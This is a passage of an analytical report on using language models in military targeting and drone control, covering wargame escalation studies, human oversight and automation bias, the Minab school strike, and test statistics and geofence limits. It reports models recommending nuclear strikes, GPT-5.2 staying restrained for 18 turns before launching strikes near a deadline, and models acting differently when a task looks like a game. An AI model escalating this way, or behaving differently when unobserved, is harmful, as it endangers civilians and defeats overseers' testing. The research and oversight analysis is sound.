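The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. The side that chose the more escalatory option generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Any action at the nuclear level, even a threat, carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more escalatory. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

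Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the end won. The table leaves out wins in the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
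| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of its games with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. But only GPT-5.2 changed its conduct much. Without a deadline, it both signalled and exercised restraint, and its opponents kept taking territory. With a deadline, it could not make up a loss later. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

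Claude was about as aggressive as before, but it misjudged an opponent that had changed. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11, and in its reasoning, it interpreted GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

An army that had watched GPT-5.2 only in exercises without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Even a long record from the same game could be misleading. Payne reports that in one 20-turn crisis, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes on the 19th. Drone missions also have deadlines, such as a failing battery or a target about to leave the area, so testers who never imposed deadlines could miss a change like this.

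The evidence for the reversal is suggestive but thin. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall among its eight deadline games by chance about 3% of the time. The deadline games also had different stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power, whereas in two of the four deadline scenarios the model's country or government might not survive, and one of those included a call for "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a contest over mineral rights, in which GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its deadline games even though national survival was not at stake.

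### How far the models went

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, which starts with a strike on a military target. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In 16 games, at least one side reached the level of strategic threats, such as a threat to destroy cities. The count of 20 may slightly overstate actual use, because a side that only threatened cities would also be counted, since that threat ranks above a tactical strike.

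Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it only once. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose actions one step and three steps lower, and accidents escalated them to all-out war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe these as its own choices. Choosing an action just below all-out war is therefore a weak safeguard if accidents can escalate it. If each action at the nuclear level has a 10% chance of an accident, a model that takes ten such actions has about a 65% chance of at least one accident.

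Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. In 658 choices, no model picked any of them. The most any model did to calm a crisis was return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Opponents also rarely backed down in response to escalation, de-escalating after fewer than one in five actions at the tactical nuclear level or above.

### A benchmark of single decisions

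Payne's games follow a crisis as it develops, but there are too few of them to measure rare choices. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked models single questions and collected about 380,000 answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model advised and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

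In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

The researchers gave each model the same escalation prompts five times, shuffling the answer options each time. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The shuffling may explain part of the disagreement. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

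The country a model advised affected how often it chose nuclear options more than added pressure did. Models chose these options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices significantly in three models, by four to eight percentage points.

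Because each question stood alone, the benchmark cannot show whether a model escalates over a long run of decisions. It is more useful for comparison with other tests of the same model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave GPT-5.2 and eight other models the last move of a ten-round game with the first nine rounds already written. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and the prompt said that its leaders expected it to win. GPT-5.2 almost always launched a nuclear strike, even when its side was far ahead and would have won anyway.

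| Test of GPT-5.2 | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One written scenario at a time | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Up to 20 turns | Reached that level in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Final move, no possible retaliation | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

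These rates measure different things, because a game offers many chances to cross a threshold and a single question offers only one. Touchent also set the model to reason only briefly. Still, nobody could have predicted the last two results from the first two. A low escalation rate is evidence of how a model behaves in the conditions of that test, and changing the time pressure, the opponent or the instructions may be enough to raise it.

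### Simple ways to reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that users can control much of the escalation and that calls to restrict the models are premature. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and ran ten simulations for each change. They either lowered the temperature, which makes the model's output less random, or added fewer than about 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

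| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to write about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

These changes are easy to make, and their effects are large. Asking about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred roughly six times across the ten unmodified simulations. The result weakens any argument that escalation is a fixed property of language models.

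It is less clear that the changes would keep reducing escalation over a long run. Escalation scores still rose during the 14 days under the two most effective changes. On the last day, each reduced escalation by about 40%, compared with averages of 48% and 57% for the whole simulation. With only ten runs, that difference may be noise, but these results give no reason to expect the benefit to last for hundreds of decisions.

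A temperature setting keeps its effect over a long sequence of decisions, but a low temperature could make a nuclear strike more likely if the strike is the model's highest-scoring answer, as it may be for GPT-5.2 near a deadline. An instruction to consider de-escalation could be left out when the context is summarized, or could lose influence through goal drift as the record of the model's own attacks grows.

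Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their objectives. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. An army whose model lost exercises this way might remove the instruction.

Touchent's experiments show that the effects of such remedies depend on the model and that they can backfire. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when its side was already winning. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93%, while telling it to do so in Japanese gave 37%. Japanese prompts reduced launches by Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same situation from 53% to 13%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Asking for more reflection made Mistral-7B less aggressive and Claude Sonnet more aggressive, so an army would have to test any such instruction on the model it planned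 to use.

### Whether a wargame predicts conduct in a war

Models may escalate because they treat the exercise as a game. Touchent found that several of nine models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. But models also escalated when Rivera and colleagues told them that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. The countries were named after colours, though, which may have revealed that the scenario was fictional. Lamparth and colleagues found that stressing that the players were only role-playing made no difference to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

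Even if the objection is right, it should not reassure an army, because real command software also gives a model a map, a list of forces and a set of possible actions. A model that escalates because its input looks like a game might also escalate when the input describes a real war.

Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. A model that conceded would usually lose territory, and all-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The absence of concessions may therefore be due more to the rules than to the models. But the rules cannot explain everything, because Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under the same ones. When Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice without offering a victory, the models seldom recommended nuclear use, though they still recommended nuclear threats. Still, a prompt that rewards winning is fairly realistic, since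 armies give orders to achieve an objective.

People escalate in these exercises too. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, 94% of human teams that were aggressive on the first move were aggressive again on the second. Of the human teams that de-escalated on the first move, 65% turned aggressive on the second, compared with 73% to 86% of the simulated teams. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models crisis exercises that teams of American students had played. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

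A rise in severity is therefore not enough to show that a model is faulty. But the models also became less like the students, matching their choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the gap would keep growing, and students in a classroom are a weak substitute for commanders. Rivera and colleagues cite wargames in which people were more cautious than the models they tested, while Payne had no human players. Human players know that nobody will die, so their choices in a game may not predict real conduct either.

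### Separating the explanations

Testers could separate these explanations by taking one crisis with a scripted opponent and changing a single feature at a time.

| Feature to change | What a difference in escalation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Present the same reports as a board game or as a live command feed | The model escalates partly because it treats the exercise as a game |
| Reward territory, reward avoiding war, or give no score | The reward for winning drives escalation |
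| Add a deadline without changing the story or the stakes | Time pressure drives escalation |
| Put the same late crisis after a short or a long record | The length of the run matters, apart from the crisis itself |
| Have officers play in place of the model | The model departs from human judgement |

If military officers escalated as much as the model in every version of the test, the crisis itself would be the most likely cause of the escalation. If the model escalated more than the officers only under a deadline, an army would know to keep it away from missions with deadlines. Testers should also change several conditions at once, because a deadline might increase escalation only when the prompt rewards winning.

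Such an experiment would need far more than 21 games. Distinguishing a 2% rate of extreme escalation from a 4% rate with the usual statistical confidence takes about 1,100 games of each version. Only models can play that many games, so the comparison with human officers would miss all but large differences.

Tests for drones should offer the options a patrol might have, such as withdrawing, issuing a warning, jamming a radar, firing on the radar or striking the base behind it. A model may be more or less aggressive in a border incident than in a nuclear crisis. Some runs should also go for hours without incident before a deadline appears, because GPT-5.2 showed restraint until it was about to lose.

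## Whether human supervisors can catch a model's errors

In one of Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the 19th. An officer who had to approve its moves would have seen 18 much milder recommendations before the one they most needed to refuse. Amodei's case for language models in targeting depends on the officer refusing that recommendation, which Khlaaf thinks is unlikely.

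Few researchers have tested whether human supervisors can catch a model's errors. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Rheault and colleagues (2026) call human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in their field. The only directly relevant evidence they found was a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted fabricated reports on cyber threats as often as real ones.

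### Three forms of supervision

A person "in the loop" must initiate each attack, while a person "on the loop" can only abort one, according to The Blaze's *how the military is computing the killing chain*. A person who only starts the mission is outside the loop. Any form of supervision works only if the person has enough time, information that does not come from the model, and real power to refuse.

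| Form | If the person does nothing | Time to decide | Independent information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each strike | No strike | Until the target moves or a deadline passes | Other evidence about the target | Freedom to reject without penalty |
| Watches and can intervene | The strike goes ahead | From the model's choice to impact | A live view of the chosen target | A stop command and a working radio link |
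| Only starts the mission | The strike goes ahead | Before launch | Knowledge of the area and of the weapon's behaviour | Authority to cancel or narrow the mission |

If an officer is distracted, a weapon that needs approval for each strike doesn't fire, and the army may lose a target, but a weapon that the officer only watches fires anyway. In a hypothetical case, one person checks the video from ten drones in turn, for five seconds each, and each drone selects its target 20 seconds before impact. A full round takes 50 seconds, so the person will often not look at a drone's video between its choice of target and the impact.

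More time does not help a reviewer who has no independent information. If the reviewer checks a recommendation against the database it was based on, the two will agree even if the database is wrong.

A supervisor's power to refuse a target depends on the organisation as well as the software. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that the United States and Israel both give people formal authority to veto each target, but that incentives, time pressure and opaque software make real control unlikely. An officer whose superiors want a thousand targets by morning can reject a few, but probably not half.

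### Experiments on automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people either to follow wrong advice or to miss problems that the software did not flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they already have a lot to think about.

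In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier.

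In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and civilians in 45.1%. These figures look inflated, because only about half of the advice was right, so 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which people had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

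Cadets switched more often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of trials) than when they heard that it was still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Trusting a system more because it has been tested extensively is sensible only if the tests resembled the conditions of the mission.

The study's results for military users are encouraging, but they do not show that training caused the cadets' lower automation bias. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the civilians' 52%, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The experiment also could not measure how often people miss something that the software fails to flag.

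A larger study of Israeli military personnel found no automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 people in two experiments, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that this difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, but cautions that this is a single study.

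These results are good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But the researchers compared trust in software with trust in people, and an officer could trust both too much. An officer who is reluctant to approve a strike may still fail to notice that its target is a school. If more detail makes officers more willing to accept the software's recommendations, that helps only when the recommendations are right.

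In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants trusted what they could see for themselves. An officer who reads a target's record at a headquarters hundreds of miles away can't see the scene.

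Early press reports suggested that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to judge each suggestion from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better training would not have solved the problem, because the operators were already following the rules.

### Training and screens that help

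Asking people to decide before they see the software's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The West Point cadets decided first, so their results may overstate how well officers would perform when their screens show the recommendation first. An army could do the same by having an analyst classify a building from recent images before seeing the model's classification. This takes longer, so a commander in a hurry would probably drop it.

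Explanations from software can increase people's over-reliance on it, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the software's answer is much easier than doing the whole task. A supervisor with a clear photograph can check "This is a launcher because of the rail on its roof" in a few seconds, while checking "Its movements fit a military pattern" might take hours. Language models also write fluently whether or not they are right, which makes their advice seem more credible.

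Supervisors can become worse at catching a model's errors as the model becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Halving a model's error rate may therefore reduce wrong strikes by less than half, because reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

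General distrust of a model would not make supervisors reliable, because people also reject good advice. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American staff used Maven for planning, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and drone video, and recommends targets and weapons.

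Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* quotes the Washington Post as saying this was Claude's first use in major war operations. These reports describe Claude supporting decisions, not releasing weapons. But a lawyer who starts from Claude's draft is checking an argument for the strike, and may never write down the case against it.

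Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). *Beyond Targeting*, the paper that quotes him, also describes an earlier demonstration in which an Army team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Reducing the staff this much may remove people who would have noticed a mistake.

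### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death counts differ. UN and Iranian officials reported at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to Military Times. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Küsters and Conradie cite Iranian media reports of 175.

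The fullest account of what went wrong comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, who spoke anonymously to the reporters behind the Los Angeles Times article. They described several failures:

- The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the two by about 2017.
- An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
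- Staff fed the old classification into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.
- The White House wanted an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one.
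- Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because they had given Maven outdated data. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

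Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the school in Minab as a target. Their support is weak. They cite a newsletter post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is "far more worrying". No public evidence shows that a language model caused the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack the school.

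The other explanations are largely compatible. People left a wrong record in the database, software passed it on quickly, and staff assumed that the software had checked it. The strike is therefore poor evidence about how often language models err. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part in approving a target, and the strike is good evidence that several layers of human review can miss an error when everyone works from the same record.

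The UN mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. American lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* reported that the Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

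Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. A check like this could have helped in Minab if it had used recent satellite images, but not if it had used only the old record. Staff may also check less carefully themselves, because they now have more reason to expect Maven to find such problems.

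According to Wattan News Agency's summary of O'Connor's article, CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe wrongly that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake became clear only after American forces had moved to make the ship submit to inspection.

### How much time each target gets

If 1,000 targets had to be reviewed in a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each, which seems too short for any real review. Sixty people on eight-hour shifts could keep 20 reviewers working in parallel at all times, which would allow about 29 minutes for each target. Planners can also check fixed targets, such as buildings, well before a war starts.

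In 29 minutes, a reviewer could compare a building with recent satellite images, but probably couldn't ask other agencies what they know. Asking them might have turned up the 2019 note about Minab. According to Dagens' *US Army says it is "drowning in data", forcing shift to AI*, a US Army colonel has said that a European war might require processing 1,500 or more targets a day, which he called "beyond the human scope". At 1,500 targets a day, twenty reviewers would have about 19 minutes for each.

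If 2% of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the wrong ones, they would stop 16 of the 20 errors, leaving four wrong strikes. At the same rates, 13,000 targets would produce 52 wrong strikes. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements from Iran. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, but that figure does not measure what share of its recommended targets are unlawful.

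A second reviewer who also caught 80% of the remaining errors would reduce the four wrong strikes to an average of 0.8. But this works only if the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. If all 20 errors come from outdated records and both reviewers rely on those records, they might catch none.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 recommendations. A weapon would need to be far more reliable than that.

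The Pentagon wants faster recommendations. Agent Network, the set of AI agents it announced in June, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems to give commanders options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. The Pentagon says in its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that the network leaves every decision to commanders.

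A commander can take longer to approve an option than the seconds an agent takes to produce it. But if the agents produce more options than staff can examine, the army must hire more reviewers, leave some options unused or spend less time on each. A defence intelligence official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge. Defense One adds that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

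### Errors from earlier steps

Even a careful reviewer can approve a wrong strike if the mistake happened earlier in the run. Suppose a scout drone labels a bus as a missile launcher at step 12, and by step 30 the model's summary lists a "confirmed launcher". At step 45, an officer must decide whether to approve a strike on it. Everything on the screen supports the strike. To find the mistake, the officer would have to go back to the image from step 12, which the summary may not include.

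Having the officer approve every step would not necessarily help. At step 12 the officer would have seen a routine report that was not linked to a strike, and each later step would have looked reasonable given the one before. The Minab error passed in a similar way from an old database entry to a target list to an approved strike.

War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can also narrow a commander's choices long before the commander knows there was a choice. This differs from the usual form of automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommends it. An officer with the power to reject the strike on the supposed launcher still cannot weigh a second drone's report of passengers if the model left it out.

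*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The supervisors felt confident but missed defects that caused no obvious failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A targeting officer could make the same mistake by confirming that the coordinates lie inside the permitted area without checking whether the building is still a barracks.

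The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading AI models are becoming harder to monitor, so an officer who reads the model's reasoning may not find the earlier mistake.

Many organisations limit the problem by keeping runs short. In a survey of 86 deployed systems cited in the same paper, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A long drone mission could include similar stops, at which an officer would review the whole record, not just the next action. The screen would need to show when each label was made, from which image, and whether any later report was independent. If the officer rejected a label, the software would have to withdraw every conclusion that depended on it, or the next request for approval could repeat the same error.

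## Whether tests and technical limits can make delegation safe enough

Even if supervisors miss some of a model's errors, an army can limit the harm by testing the system until there is good evidence of how rarely the system fails, and by surrounding the model with ordinary software that blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs. Blocking actions also makes testing easier, because the system can do fewer things.

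### What a clean test record proves

A useful test supports a claim like "fewer than one mission in 10,000 ends in a wrong strike", for missions of a stated length under stated conditions. One in 10,000 is the highest failure rate allowed at the strictest level of the engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West cite.

If testers see n missions in a row without a wrong strike, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a wrong strike per mission is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that every mission has the same probability p of a wrong strike, independently of the others, so the chance of n clean missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest p they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which means n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1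 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean missions | Highest failure rate still possible | Flying time at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3.4 years |

(The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is too inaccurate for ten missions.) Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 missions without a wrong strike. If one mission fails, the testers need about 47,000 in total. If engineers change the system in response, the count starts again from zero.

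A system with a true failure rate of one in 20,000 missions, half the allowed rate, would still probably not pass this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 missions without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, a developer needs a system far safer than the standard requires, or a much longer test that allows a few failures.

Testers can run that many missions in simulators, since many can run at once. But the result then depends on how closely the simulated scenes resemble real ones, which testers can check only with real flights.

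### Whole missions, new versions and a changing enemy

The calculation works only if each trial is a whole mission. If a mission contains 200 decisions, a test of 30,000 separate decisions cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 2% per mission. It would also miss failures that take time to develop, such as a rule disappearing from a summary.

The trials must also differ from one another. If testers run 100 scenarios 300 times each, they learn a lot about those 100 scenarios, but a model that always fails in some other kind of scenario will still pass. Testers also need to vary the wording of orders. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that on a test of school mathematics, the median model failed at least one reworded version of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly.

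Test results apply only to the exact system tested. One version of Claude marked targets far more readily than an earlier one, so a model needs to be tested again after an update. Changes to the software around it or to its standing instructions can also make new tests necessary. An army could stop updating the model to keep its test results valid, but an enemy would then have years to learn how to fool it.

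Trials sample situations at random, but an enemy can choose which situations a model faces. If a model misreads one scene in 10,000, an enemy who discovers which one can arrange it every day. Even an accurate failure rate from the trials would then be useless for predicting how often the model fails against that enemy.

Models can also fail when an army moves to a new place, even if they worked well in the old one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition was trained mainly on data from the war in Afghanistan. When the United States tried to use it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, it was of little use until staff added satellite images of Ukraine.

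### Humanity's First Exam

People can easily tell a bus from a truck in good light, so tests made of easy questions are more relevant to targeting than tests of advanced physics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people could answer without special knowledge. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

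The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of a question, they averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%. Compounding explains some of that drop, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right are all right only 89% of the time. The five models could solve every group of questions on at least some tries, so they had the ability but did not apply it reliably.

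Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason reduces many other errors, but it helped far less with images than with text. This limits its value for targeting, which most needs better perception of images.

An approaching drone sees the same vehicle many times from changing angles, which is more like the repeated questions than the single try. Suppose a model mislabels a bus as a launcher in 3% of frames, independently each time. Over 20 frames, the chance of at least one wrong label is 46%, so software that strikes on the first "launcher" label would attack the bus almost half the time. If the software instead required that label in each of three frames chosen in advance, the chance of a false match would fall to about one in 37,000.

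That improvement depends on the errors being independent, and many are not. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 visual tasks and found that one failure in five came from misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. When five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. A second model may therefore repeat the first one's mistake in telling a medic from a soldier.

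The 86% is not an estimate of targeting accuracy. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly, so the test is harder for models than ordinary scenes are. Smoke, distance and deception make scenes in combat harder still. The result is evidence that models can score well on single images and still recognize things unreliably, but it is weaker evidence of how unreliable they would be on a battlefield.

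### Limits outside the model

Engineers can build limits outside the model that still apply when it fails to retain an order or misinterprets a scene, so an army does not have to rely on the model alone.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software checks every command | Actions that break a rule the software can calculate | Rules that depend on what an object is or what a person intends |
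| Fixed area, time and number of weapons | Strikes elsewhere, later or in greater numbers | Civilians inside the area before the deadline |
| Fresh human authorisation after a set number of steps | Long runs that nobody has looked at | Errors that the person cannot see |
| Task record outside the model's context | Lost orders and unverified claims of success | False observations that pass verification |

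A cap on the number of munitions is crude but useful, because it limits the worst case even if errors cluster. A drone group that carries two munitions can make at most two wrong strikes before it has to return.

### A drone interface that checks every command

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, built a server that sits between a language model and a drone's autopilot. The model can only request actions, and the server checks each request against the drone's current state, altitude and speed limits, and a geofence (the boundary of the permitted area). If a check malfunctions, the server blocks the command. The checks add about 0.12 milliseconds, so leaving them out would save almost no time.

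Eleven models flew a set of simulated missions five times on each of two kinds of autopilot. In one mission, the models received an order to fly the drone 50 kilometres north, far outside the geofence. The drone stayed inside the geofence in all 110 trials of this mission. The models declined the order in 48 trials, and the server blocked the attempt in the other 62.

By the rule of three, the fence's failure rate could still be almost 5% after 62 blocked attempts. But engineers do not have to rely on that statistic. The fence is a fixed calculation on coordinates, so they can read the code and test edge cases, as they can with a ship's gun. They can still make mistakes. Ramos Silva and Burke report that five times in their own code, confusion between different ways of measuring altitude had turned an order to fly 20 metres above the launch point into an order to fly underground.

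The study also shows why software should enforce time limits. When the prompt asked for a hover of about ten seconds, the models held it for between 1 and 27 seconds, and only 24% of the flights were within two seconds of the requested time. A language model has no clock, so it cannot judge when a strike window has closed unless it gets that information from outside.

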